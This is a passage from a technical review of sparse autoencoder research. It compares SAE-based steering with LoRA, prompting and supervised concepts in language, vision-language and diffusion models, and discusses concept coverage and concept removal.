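Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, dropping latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA in *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
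| Prompting in *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They attribute a two- to threefold improvement to filtering the latents, but their scores were already higher than those in *AxBench* before they removed any. Filtering alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, where three quarters of the improvement came from other differences between the two tests, perhaps the steering formula.

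The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. In a separate experiment, even the 0.01 threshold removed about 60% of the latents. Selection therefore helps with finding latents that steer well, but not with steering toward a chosen concept whose latent fails the test. The output score may also miss latents for abstract concepts, such as sarcasm, that change a text without making any particular word likely.

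Jørgensen and Hansen instead changed how the latents were labelled. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed when they scored only whether the concept appeared in the answer.

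This is good evidence that poor labels had held SAEs back. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so labels that fit a latent's inputs well also tended to predict its effect on the output. That fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' finding that a latent's input and output roles rarely coincide, unless well-labelled topic latents are an exception.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because the LoRA score came from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The researchers tested only the best 50 pairs per forum from an SAE with about 131,000 latents, and they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with this method.

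The judge's ratings also contained errors. When a "spain" latent made Gemma write code with Spanish text in it, the judge gave the output zero for the concept. Some low scores therefore occur because the judge interpreted a label too narrowly, but this probably affects other methods as well as SAEs.

### Steering what an image model sees

An image encoder turns pictures into vectors and, unlike a chatbot, cannot be given instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents can control the models that use these vectors. Their main SAE, the Matryoshka SAE from the comparison of dead latents, had 64 latents for each dimension of a CLIP image encoder. This encoder supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

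They showed LLaVA a blank white image, set one latent to a high value and asked for a one-word description of the picture. The steering score was the similarity in meaning between the answer and the latent's label. A latent labelled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher", while one labelled "rubble" made it answer "Shadow". The researchers combined these scores with their interpretability scores to divide the latents into four groups:

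| Interpretability | Steering | Share, split at the average steering score | Share, split at the score of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 36% | 18% |
| High | Low | 20% | 10% |
| Low | High | 25% | 43% |
| High | High | 19% | 29% |

By the first split, 81% of the latents scored low on at least one measure. This figure depends heavily on the cutoff, since splitting at an average always puts many latents below it. The second split compares the latents with the encoder's own neurons. The neurons scored 0.173 on average and the SAE's latents scored 0.232, with 73% of the latents steering better than an average neuron.

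The neurons form a complete bank, so this experiment directly compares a complete bank with an over-complete one. The over-complete bank gave somewhat better control, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also beat PCA or ICA, whose atoms can mix neurons.

An interpretable latent was only slightly more likely to steer well. Among latents with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steering scores, compared with 41% of the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues also steered UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP vectors, and good control in one model didn't carry over to the other. For the 1,329 concepts tested in both, the correlation between the two steering scores was only 0.06, although the models used different versions of the encoder.

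### Pruning latents and adding chosen concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues then built a concept-bottleneck SAE, which combines the best latents of an ordinary SAE with concepts that the user chooses:

1. Add up each latent's interpretability and steering scores, keep the best 30,000 latents and delete the rest.
2. Compare the user's list of concepts with the labels of the remaining latents, and add a new latent for each missing concept.
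3. Train only the new latents. One part of the training reduces the reconstruction error that the deletions caused, and another matches each latent's activity to CLIP's own estimate of how well the concept's name fits the image.
4. Encode the rebuilt activation again and train the new atoms so that their concepts remain detectable in it.

Nobody has to label images by hand, because CLIP supplies the estimates. The finished banks scored higher than the original SAEs in all three models:

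| Model | Interpretability before | Interpretability after | Steering before | Steering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.198 | 0.261 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 0.194 | 0.291 | 0.179 | 0.192 |
| UnCLIP | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.642 | 0.659 |

The steering scores here come from setting all other latents to zero. UnCLIP's scores are on a different scale because they compare images instead of words. The researchers report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steering across all models and measures.

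But most of the gain in steering for LLaVA-1.5 comes from removing low-scoring latents from the average. The 30,000 surviving latents had an average score of 0.263, and the deleted ones 0.144. The new latents scored 0.231, so adding them brought the bank's average slightly below that of the survivors alone. Deleting weak latents makes a bank easier to search, but it doesn't improve control over any concept the bank already represented well.

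The new latents represent concepts the user asked for, and they still steered better than the original SAE's average of 0.198. A bank of supervised concepts with no SAE latents scored 0.238. As in *AxBench*, training with knowledge of the concept helped more than having many unsupervised atoms to choose from.

### A large bank can still lack the right concept

The supervised additions matter because size alone does not guarantee coverage. Kulkarni and colleagues matched every latent of the original SAE to its closest concept on several lists and counted how many concepts had at least one latent:

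| Concept list | Concepts on the list | Share with a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Broden, a set of visual concepts | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM, concepts related to ImageNet | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER, concepts related to ImageNet | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The SAE had 65,536 latents, more than three for every word on the longest list, but 72% of those words had no corresponding latent. It also missed many concepts related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet images.

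Part of the decline comes from the method of counting. Each latent can count towards only one concept per list, so near-synonyms on a longer list compete for the same latents, and a word without its own latent may still have a reasonable substitute. Many common English words don't describe anything visible. The count may also include concepts with no usable latent, because every latent gets a label even when the best match is poor. The figures therefore don't measure the share of concepts a user can control, but they do show that a user can't rely on finding a particular concept.

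### Editing and removing concepts in diffusion models

Text-to-image diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt. An SAE can act either on the vectors that represent the text or on activations inside the image generator. Kim and Ghadiyaram took the first approach in *Concept Steerers* (2025). According to *SAEmnesia* (2025), they trained SAEs on the text vectors and used the atoms to change concepts before the text reached the generator. *SAEmnesia* describes the edits as effective but warns that changing only the text vectors can leave a model open to attacks that exploit its deeper layers.

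Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, instead trained an SAE on the image generator's own activations, without concept labels. They then found the latents associated with an unwanted concept and suppressed them during generation. The usual alternative is to change the model's weights so that it no longer produces the concept. They report better results than competing methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators, and that their method withstands adversarial attacks and can remove several concepts in succession. Generation takes about 10% longer, and removal is less accurate for concepts that the SAE never saw in training.

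SAEs may be better suited to removing concepts than to adding them. Suppressing a latent has no effect where it is inactive, so unrelated parts of the image can stay unchanged. Adding a concept means adding its atom to activations that didn't contain it, possibly at a strength the network never produces on its own.

But removing a concept also depends on finding all the relevant latents. According to *SAEmnesia*, *SAeUron*'s training without labels often spreads one concept over several latents, so removal takes more computation. *SAEmnesia* therefore adds supervision to SAE training. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) also uses concept identities to train the SAE so that different concepts activate different patterns of latents. Both methods keep the SAE but, like the concept-bottleneck SAE, no longer train it entirely without labels.

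### Discovering concepts or acting on them

Peng and colleagues distinguish detection and steering, where the user names a concept at the start, from discovery, where the goal is to find the relevant concept. They argue for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, but other methods may work better for detection and steering.

They give separate reasons why SAEs do poorly at detection and steering. A reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, and usually less, so an SAE has no advantage as a detector. In steering, prompting is hard to beat because developers have trained language models to follow instructions. But this doesn't explain why difference-in-means also beat the SAE in *AxBench*, or why supervised concepts steered better than the average SAE latent in an image encoder, which can't be prompted. Both methods, like probes, benefit from being given the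 concept in advance.

As an example of discovery, Peng and colleagues cite a study by Movva and colleagues of why some news headlines attract more readers. Movva's team trained an SAE on vectors for whole headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement and turned their labels into hypotheses. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from prompting a language model, from topic models or from the vectors' original coordinates. People also rated them as more helpful. The comparison with the original coordinates favours an over-complete bank over a complete one, but it doesn't include PCA or ICA, and the study explains readers' behaviour rather than a model's.

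In their other main example, which does involve text generation, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had planned the ending. The researchers then changed the activations to check that these concepts affected what the model wrote.

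The example also shows that discovery and control are not fully separate. Without the intervention, the active "rabbit" latent would have shown only a correlation. Steering can therefore help test an explanation even when it is too clumsy to use in a product. Peng and colleagues point out that unreliable latents are less of a problem in discovery, because the analyst can check a proposed concept directly in the data and then stop using the latent. In steering, an unreliable latent damages the result itself.

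The results on removing concepts from diffusion models are the clearest exception to their distinction, since the user names the unwanted concept in advance. Peng and colleagues accept this, citing both *SAeUron* and Arad and colleagues as signs that SAEs may also become competitive on known concepts. Poor coverage is a problem for both uses, because an analyst cannot steer with a concept that has no latent and is unlikely to discover it.

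The two uses can also work together. Wu and colleagues took a list of about 16,000 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's SAEs and trained a separate steering direction for each with ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means. The resulting banks are also over-complete, with about seven atoms per dimension for Gemma-2-2B, but their directions were learned from labelled examples. This takes little data, and 144 examples cost less than one cent to generate, but it requires a description clear enough to produce those examples. Some latents change the output without having a clear label, and the SAE's own atom may be the only direction available for them. These made up a quarter of Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE by their first split.
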